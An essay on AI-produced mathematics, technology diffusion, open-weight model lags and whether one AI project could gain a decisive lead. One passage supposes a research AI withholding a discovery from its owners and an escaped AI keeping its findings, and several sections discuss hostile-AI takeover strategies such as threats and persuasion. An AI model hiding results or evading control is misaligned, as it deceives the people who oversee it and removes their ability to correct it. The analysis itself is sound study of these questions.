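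AI companies have shared a great deal of mathematics. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 papers in October. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. But the companies decide what to release and when. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that Alpöge said the timing of the announcement was subject to a constraint, which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

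Companies also decide who gets the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI lists itself as the author of its AI's papers, while Anthropic has listed Claude. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that credit and responsibility should stay with people. Credit matters much less to the balance of power than who controls the release, because putting Claude's name on a paper doesn't let Claude sell the result or keep it secret.

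Grace's argument fails if AI systems withhold results from their owners. She gives the example of an AI that writes advertisements without pay but words them to slightly further its own goals. A research AI could similarly report nine discoveries and keep the tenth. This would be hard to notice, because nobody knows in advance what the AI ought to find, and a withheld theorem would look like a problem it had failed to solve. To benefit, though, the AI would need somewhere to store the result and computers to develop it in secret, and owners can watch for those more easily than for a missing idea. An AI that had already escaped human control could keep everything it found.

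### Copying a hostile AI's strategy

People might not need to understand an AI's inventions if they had an equally capable AI on their side. Paul Christiano sets out this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a corresponding one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

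The name comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts its owner, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then "steal" that strategy.

Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. If the people form 99 equal groups and each does as well as the AI, each of the 100 parties should end up with 1% of the influence on average, so people as a whole keep 99%. Their own AI can work out plans as good as the hostile AI's, so they don't have to spy on it and imitate it, which might be too slow. If the hostile AI would get rich by trading shares, theirs can trade shares too and keep the profits for them.

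Christiano thinks the assumption is most likely to fail because alignment is hard. If every very clever AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would work well for someone who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals couldn't copy that strategy to get what they want.

People are also more fragile than software. A hostile AI could release an engineered plague, or threaten to, and an AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to use resources to protect them. The hostile AI could also persuade people. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what the owner wants, without tampering with the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to almost no one, but few would accept that.

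Threats can also favor the weaker side. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The people with the other 99% can't copy this strategy, since they would be threatening to destroy what they already have. Christiano also accepts that an AI might gain a one-time advantage if it cares more about the distant future than people do, because people will spend some of their resources on the present.

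In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes may have to respect the user's mistakes too, in which case it will do worse than a hostile AI that pursues its own goal as well as it can. Christiano answered that the AI should not take its user's wishes too narrowly. He had in mind an instruction closer to "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company".

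That helps with mistaken instructions, but the user still has to judge what the AI proposes. Christiano has described an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. If people reject every such proposal, they give up everything their AI could do that they don't understand, while a hostile AI can still use inventions like these. If they accept, they have to trust their AI. So people with a trustworthy AI could keep their share of influence without understanding its inventions, but they would need some other way to know that it was trustworthy. They would also need an AI about as good as the hostile one, because if the hostile AI is well ahead of every other system, none of them could copy its strategy.

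### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

In some parts of mathematics, people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI or understanding what it did. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where prime numbers occur. It states that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line.

Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, the language that OpenAI's agents also used for their Navier–Stokes proof. It came with a short note outlining the argument instead of an ordinary paper. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the outline reads "like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously.

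A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already examined. Several proof checkers, some written by outside groups and in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

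Mathematicians can use the theorem straight away. Many papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a more general version of it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to be right only if a generalized version held. Alpöge's proof covers that version, so people can now rely on the test even if they can't follow the proof.

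Even after a machine has checked a proof, people still have to understand what it proves. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its reader thinks it means. This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had written the statement long before AI found the proof. If an AI invented a new theory with its own definitions, somebody would have to understand those first. Only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with any Lean code, and Xena reports that three of the others had to be retracted because of a sign error.

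An ordinary written proof can be readable but unreliable. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within hours, readers using AI models found problems in it. People could rely on Alpöge's proof, but they could not read it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. By that standard, the 17 million lines are not a proof. But this is a dispute about what to call a proof, and the hypothesis is true either way. Their argument is stronger as a point about what mathematicians want. Knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't help anyone solve the next problem, but the ideas in the proof might.

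### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Within days, people had made the proof much shorter. *Riemann Hypothesis Proof Code Just Slashed by 99.5%* (Jay, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how volunteers first tried to trim it. Only one of the proof's more than 175,000 files contained comments. The volunteers found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the proof, while the rest developed the tools it needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. But when they deleted everything the result didn't use, the proof shrank by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

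On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new version passed every check and proves the same theorems as the original.

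The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the original was much longer than it had to be. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the real figure was 60,000. He hadn't expected to produce anything readable, so he let the proof grow, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

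A shorter proof is also not necessarily clearer. Sernau's team published a second version for human readers, with explanations and a guide to its structure. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact version. The company whose AI had found the proof produced both versions with that AI's help. The volunteers without access to Anthropic's staff had made almost no progress.

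### Where human readers get stuck

The overall structure of the proof turned out to be fairly simple. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), breaks it into 14 components. The hard part is to show that a certain sum over prime numbers, after subtracting its expected size, never exceeds

*x*<sup>1/2 + 9ε</sup>

for any *x* between *Y* and *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>. Here ε can be as small as one likes, and *Y* can be as large as one likes. The rest of the argument is by contradiction. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of Riemann's line, that zero would eventually push the sum above the limit, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

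Mathematicians know how to do this last part but are stuck on the limit itself. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini, and its second version appeared two days after the proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation on December 2 in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it too leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that.

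This is quick progress for twelve days, and many people want to continue it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theater on December 1 to hear about the proof. But the missing part contains the new ideas. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects it to take years to distill the ideas. At least the argument builds on mathematics that humans developed and specialists already know.

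### Proofs that people have absorbed

People have understood some other AI proofs more fully. In August, Claude (2026) was the sole named author of a paper on the zeros of the zeta function. The mathematicians Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge independently rederived the argument and took responsibility for communicating it. Anyone who can rederive a proof in this way no longer depends on the AI for that result.

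In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced. The proof concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) brought it down to 1.9992.

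The new method has almost no practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and each step may take longer than before. The method is valuable because it shows that an exponent of 2 is not a barrier, and because other researchers may be able to lower the exponent further. They can do that only if they understand the method, so nearly all the benefit of a result like this depends on people understanding it.

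In November the startup Physical Superintelligence used another internal Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had read through the proof and understood it.

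These cases show that AI proofs aren't generally beyond human understanding, and that people can sometimes still improve them. But in each case, some of the best people in a field gave their full attention to one result. OpenAI released 722 papers at once, and most of them are unlikely to get that much attention.

### When authors don't understand their own papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules because of this problem. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their names. Each paper must come with a video in which one of its authors explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

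The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions. By November 2026, the public list of submissions for the 2027 conference had 1,665 papers. The number of experts who can judge them has surely not doubled, so even if every paper is correct, people will probably understand a smaller share of them.

The video is a sensible test, because explaining a proof is harder than submitting one. But it only shows that an author can explain the work, perhaps after coaching from an AI, not that they could have found it or could take it further. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, similarly requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand, according to Quanta Magazine. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test how well the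 candidate understands them.

All of these rules give researchers a reason to understand what AI finds, but a company that only wants a working product may be content not to know how it works.

### Why proofs may be easier to take up

Several things make proofs easier for people to take up than other things AI might invent. Anyone can download a complete proof without needing a factory or years of practice. A computer can check every step, so readers who get lost can still know that the proof is valid. People chose most of the problems and already understood the questions. The companies also wanted everyone to see their results, if only to win the credit.

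A new way to manufacture chips would have few of these advantages. The instructions might leave out skills that engineers learn only on the job, and the only way to check the instructions would be to build the factory. The owner would probably keep the method secret, as the owner of a new weapon would.

In one respect, though, proofs are harder to take up than drugs, because patients can benefit from a drug that nobody understands, provided that trials have shown it to be safe and effective. People who only want to live well can take up many inventions this way, so AI need not leave them behind in what they have, though they would fall behind in what they can do for themselves. Someone who uses a drug without knowing how it works can't design a better one, and if the AI that designed it stopped cooperating, people could only go on making what they already had.

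The mathematics of 2026 was also a fairly easy test because AI had only just overtaken the experts. AI's proofs rested mostly on theories that people had developed, so readers could start from what they knew. If AI spends years building new theories on its own earlier ones, a mathematician will have to learn them all before understanding the latest result.

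## How fast technology spreads between human groups

People can usually learn to make and use what other people invent, and economists have measured how long this takes. The result depends on whether they measure the time until a technology first reaches a country or until most people there use it.

### Arrival and wide use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies, averaging over a century for steamships and motor ships but under 20 years for personal computers and mobile phones.

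Records seldom show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Use typically climbs steeply and then more slowly. A late start shifts this whole curve to the right, while low uptake lowers it. The 45 years start at the invention, and even leading countries need some time to adopt, so the typical follower was less than 45 years behind the leaders.

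In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri studied when technologies arrived in a country separately from how much people used them. A telephone exchange in the capital counts as arrival even if the rest of the country has no telephones. Over two centuries, the delay before new technologies arrived in poor countries shrank toward the delay in rich countries, but the gap in use after arrival grew.

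Even the same equipment can produce very different results. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), the economic historian Gregory Clark compared cotton mills around the world in 1910. One worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 British workers, or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China, and differences in machinery did not explain the gap.

### Britain's export bans

Britain tried for over a century to keep its industrial lead by law. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled craftsmen for work abroad, and from 1774 it banned exports of textile machinery. It let craftsmen leave freely in 1824 and dropped the last restrictions on machinery in 1843.

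English textile technology spread abroad through emigrants who knew how to build the machines. Samuel Slater had learned the trade in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1789 he sailed to America without revealing his occupation. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, already owned imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater had working machines by the end of 1790. Another Englishman, William Cockerill, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

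Brown's useless machines suggest that Britain was right to worry about losing craftsmen as well as equipment. The bans may have somewhat delayed the technology's spread, since Arkwright patented his machine in 1769, 21 years before Slater got his running. But the bans could not stop a determined person from memorizing the design and leaving.

### Which countries caught up

A country that is behind the most advanced ones can grow very quickly by adopting methods that already exist. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about four-fifths in 1990. South Korea's rose from roughly a tenth in 1960 to half in 2000. Both countries bought foreign machines and licenses, sent students abroad and built companies that could improve on what they had bought.

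Many other countries had access to much of the same technology but did not catch up. Lant Pritchett estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that the richest country's income per person was about nine times the poorest's in 1870 and 45 times in 1990. Since the 1990s, poorer countries have on average grown slightly faster than rich ones, but at that pace catching up would take generations. The record supports the claim that technology spreads, but not that its spread keeps groups roughly equal.

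### How technology gets from one group to another

Trade is usually the easiest way for technology to spread between groups. A company can buy a machine or rent an AI model over the internet without knowing how to make either. But the company needs the money, and the seller or the seller's government can refuse to supply the technology or stop supplying it later.

Migrants bring know-how that machines and manuals don't contain, as Slater did. Governments can obstruct this movement with visa rules, and employers with contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

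Copying a technology starts from the finished product. Patents can make copying illegal, and a complicated product may not reveal how it was made. Copying also takes time. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet Union and its allies had their own versions in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. In AI, a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The stronger model's owner can make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts.

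A country can steal technology that its owner refuses to sell, but it must be able to use what it steals. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, analyzed the reports that East German informants sent home between 1970 and 1989. The reports narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany, and helped most in industries that were already close to the Western level. Good security can block spies, but it also makes it harder for an organization's own staff to share what they know.

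People can rediscover a technology without any contact with its inventor. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Secrecy does little to prevent this, and even a rumor of success can set others to work, as it did in the Navier–Stokes case. The main obstacle is the cost of the equipment needed to repeat the discovery.

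### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can run it the same day. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best closed models, whose parameters stay private. It put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The increase is too small to show a trend, since the earlier estimate had an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch AI used slightly different methods for the two estimates.

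Researchers calculate such a lag by taking the best open-weight model available on a given day and finding when a closed model first reached its score. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. On November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

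The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But American companies can download Kimi too, so Kimi's 93-day lag matters more to anyone who only wants a good model.

Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is the lag averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28. Its index combines many benchmarks, so each model's score is uncertain. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous standard. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

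The lag also varies widely around the average. By Epoch AI's estimate, an open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Why the lag can look too short

These estimates count from when a company releases a model, not from when it first has one. No such index includes a model that outsiders can't test, like the internal Anthropic model that produced the 3SUM proof in October. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, its real lead over a rival that releases its models immediately is three months longer than the estimate. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

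Public benchmarks can also make open-weight models look better than they are. Developers can see the questions on these tests and train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. A company that switches to an open-weight model may therefore find it further behind closed models at ordinary work than its public score suggests.

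Some errors go the other way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, so it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

### Lags in cyber skills

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in their ability to break into computer systems. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

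The range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few networks. AISI also can't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they are bad at long tasks.

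Evidence is mixed on whether cyber skills spread more slowly than other AI abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, compared with Epoch AI's overall figure of four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. Lags also differ between other abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

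Anthropic tried to slow the spread of advanced cyber skills. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected organizations that could use it for defense. This kept others from using Anthropic's model, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities five months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

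### The falling cost of old abilities

A group that can get a model must also be able to afford to run it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. Costs can fall much faster on a single test. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 1/750 of that.

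If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run cost $5 million and its price fell at the average rate, a similar run would cost about $385,000 after one year and $30,000 after two. A university department could then afford a run that only a large company could pay for in 2026. However, the trend is based on benchmark scores, so a run with thousands of agents might not get cheaper at the same rate.

Open-weight models are often cheaper too. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on one of AISI's simulated networks, and at list prices a long attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for Claude. Smaller open-weight models can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models match the best AI from a year or less earlier.

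Lower costs help followers reach the leader's old position, but they also let the leader run 13 times as many copies for the same money or spend the savings on something more ambitious.

### Chips and computing capacity

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers got around this partly by renting chips in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

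It is too early to see whether the rule affects the lag. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Such a slowdown could increase the average lag. Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing leading open-weight models, and each was two months behind at release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before each new release, an average of five. With a release every year, it would grow from two months to 14, an average of eight. Models trained with less computing power would probably also be further behind at release.

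The chip controls resemble Britain's ban on exporting machinery, but chips are much harder to reproduce. Slater could rebuild spinning machines from memory with the help of local craftsmen. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no engineer could memorize the whole design. Export controls also give the targeted country a strong reason to develop its own supply. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

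Two groups with the same model can still be very unequal if one has more computers to run it on. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The Tennessee site could run about 14 times as many copies of the same model. This compares two sites, not the two countries' total capacity, but a company needs a large site to train a very large model or put many thousands of agents on one problem.

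In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights of such a model spreads it further than the company could by itself, but mainly to people who already have computing power.

### From having AI to using it

Organizations often take much longer to use a technology well than to obtain it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Around 1900, about two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Many early adopters just replaced a steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor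 and rearranged the work around it.

AI needs no new wiring in most offices, so it can spread faster. But a US Census Bureau survey found that only about 9% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, more than two years after GPT-4 came out. The figure is surely higher now, and it leaves out employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge. Even so, it was low for a technology that most of these businesses could have started using immediately.

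Slow adoption holds back leaders as well as followers, so having slightly older models can matter little. If hospitals in one country take ten years to reorganize around AI and hospitals in another take five, the second country may benefit more from AI even if its models are six months older. AI companies face much less of this delay in their own research.

### A discovery made twice and kept secret

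In December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Both companies had been testing unreleased models, so an index based on public releases would have shown nothing unusual.

The companies told the US government about their findings, restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long one company was ahead of the other. They also haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. But if two competitors could find such weaknesses within months of each other, neither could count on being the only one for long. The companies point out that "American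 labs are not the only research labs".

Secrecy has failed to prevent rediscovery in this field before. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an important method of encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method in 1977 and published it, so GCHQ had the method to itself for only four years.

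Anthropic and OpenAI want secrecy only to give people time to switch to newer standards that don't have these weaknesses. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models took four to seven months to acquire the same ability, they would have it between April and July 2027. They may well take longer, because those lags are measured from the release of a closed model, and the public has no access to the models that made these discoveries. But every other research group now knows from the announcement that there is something to find.

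## When a technological lead grows and when it closes

Open-weight models have recently stayed within a few months of the best closed ones. The leader may still pull away if it can keep its discoveries to itself and use them to make more, but if those discoveries also help everyone behind it, the whole field speeds up.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means an AI improving itself very quickly. As Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view, a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Hanson's later description of how this is supposed to happen. A small team would find one big innovation in AI design, and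 its improved AI would help it find several more. Soon the AI would be better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson compared this to the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this, and said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and those improvements usually come from a large community of builders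 and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools did too little to help his team improve those tools further. Better software did not give the team better brains, and they still bought their chips and electricity from companies whose products they could not improve. By contrast, an AI that redesigns its own thinking improves the system that does the redesigning.

The two agreed on much of what lets one competitor pull ahead. Winning once may make it easier to win again, and quality may depend on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay closer together if they need each other's products, follow the same technical standards and learn from each other's leaks. Hanson thought information had become much leakier over history, which would explain why no single group kept farming or industry to itself.

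Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI systems would share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that each system would store concepts in its own way, so relearning everything would be easier than importing it. Hanson replied that this was typical of academic prototypes, and that commercial developers would settle on common standards. Hanson now looks closer to right, because the leading companies build broadly similar models that can read each other's text, and a developer can train one model on another's answers. But Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Today's models were developed in a way much closer to that than he expected, although their training data includes the store of human knowledge that he said an AI would have to inherit.

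Hanson eventually thought their dispute came down to how many powerful insights into AI design remained to be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he considered even that far too little for a small team to overtake the world. If AI systems improved mainly by accumulating knowledge that developers shared, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

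Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked why the country that knows the most doesn't keep moving further ahead, given that knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not import anything from them.

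### Idea leads and clock-time leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later coauthored *AI 2027*, argued that one project could pull ahead even if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. He started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

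In his model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can build on its own hoard and all public ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100, and ten rivals have hoarded 50 each. The rivals have 500 secret ideas between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas in total, while the leader can use 1,100. The leader therefore makes discoveries slightly faster than any one rival, and its hoard grows faster too, even if it never outpaces the rest of the world combined.

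Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think a project could keep its secrets for long enough. He expected leaks and spying to become only a little faster, because they would still depend on people and their institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors would support a company that sold little, as DeepMind's parent company was then doing for about a billion dollars a year. A single company leaks less than a whole economy such as Britain's, which failed to keep its industrial technology to itself.

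He imagined the leader's one-year lead shrinking to six months. He wrote that if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, six months would equal 15 to 150 years of that era. The correct figure is 5 to 50 years. The difference matters because he thought a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to take over the world at that time.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He had confused two ways to measure a lead. An idea lead is how many more discoveries the leader has than the follower. A clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the point where the leader is now. If the number of ideas grows continuously at a rate *g*, then

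clock-time lead = ln(1 + idea lead) / *g*

Suppose the leader has 135 ideas and the follower has 100, an idea lead of 35%. If the follower's ideas grow at 10% a year, it needs ln(1.35)/0.10 ≈ 3 years to reach 135.

If both projects keep all their ideas to themselves and grow only on their own, the follower repeats the leader's path, always three years behind. After ten years the leader has 367 ideas and the follower 272, so the gap has grown from 35 ideas to 95. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between them grows, but if the second car enters the ramp three seconds after the first, it also reaches the highway three seconds after it.

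Most projects also benefit from what others publish. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources, which the follower can use too. If this shared progress raises both projects' growth rate from 10% to 100% a year, a 35% lead in ideas puts the leader only about 0.3 years ahead instead of 3.

The percentage lead is likely to shrink as well. If each project gains 900 public ideas, the leader has 1,035 and the follower 1,000. At a growth rate of 100% a year, the follower would make up that 3.5% in less than two weeks.

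Faster progress may also reduce the lead that a project needs. Suppose that dominating the world took a 30-year lead at the old pace, but would take only a three-year lead if progress were ten times as fast. If a three-year lead also shrinks to 0.3 years, the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs, so speeding everything up equally doesn't make its lead decisive. To benefit, the leader would have to keep its three-year lead while everyone got faster, which Kokotajlo had come to think was almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

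He still thought a decisive lead was possible. A company would probably gain one, he thought, if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years. He reported that Christiano found such a lead plausible for a major country, but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not need to outfight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

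### When the larger economy grows faster

A country might also pull ahead because its economy is bigger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

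If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson's alternative is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

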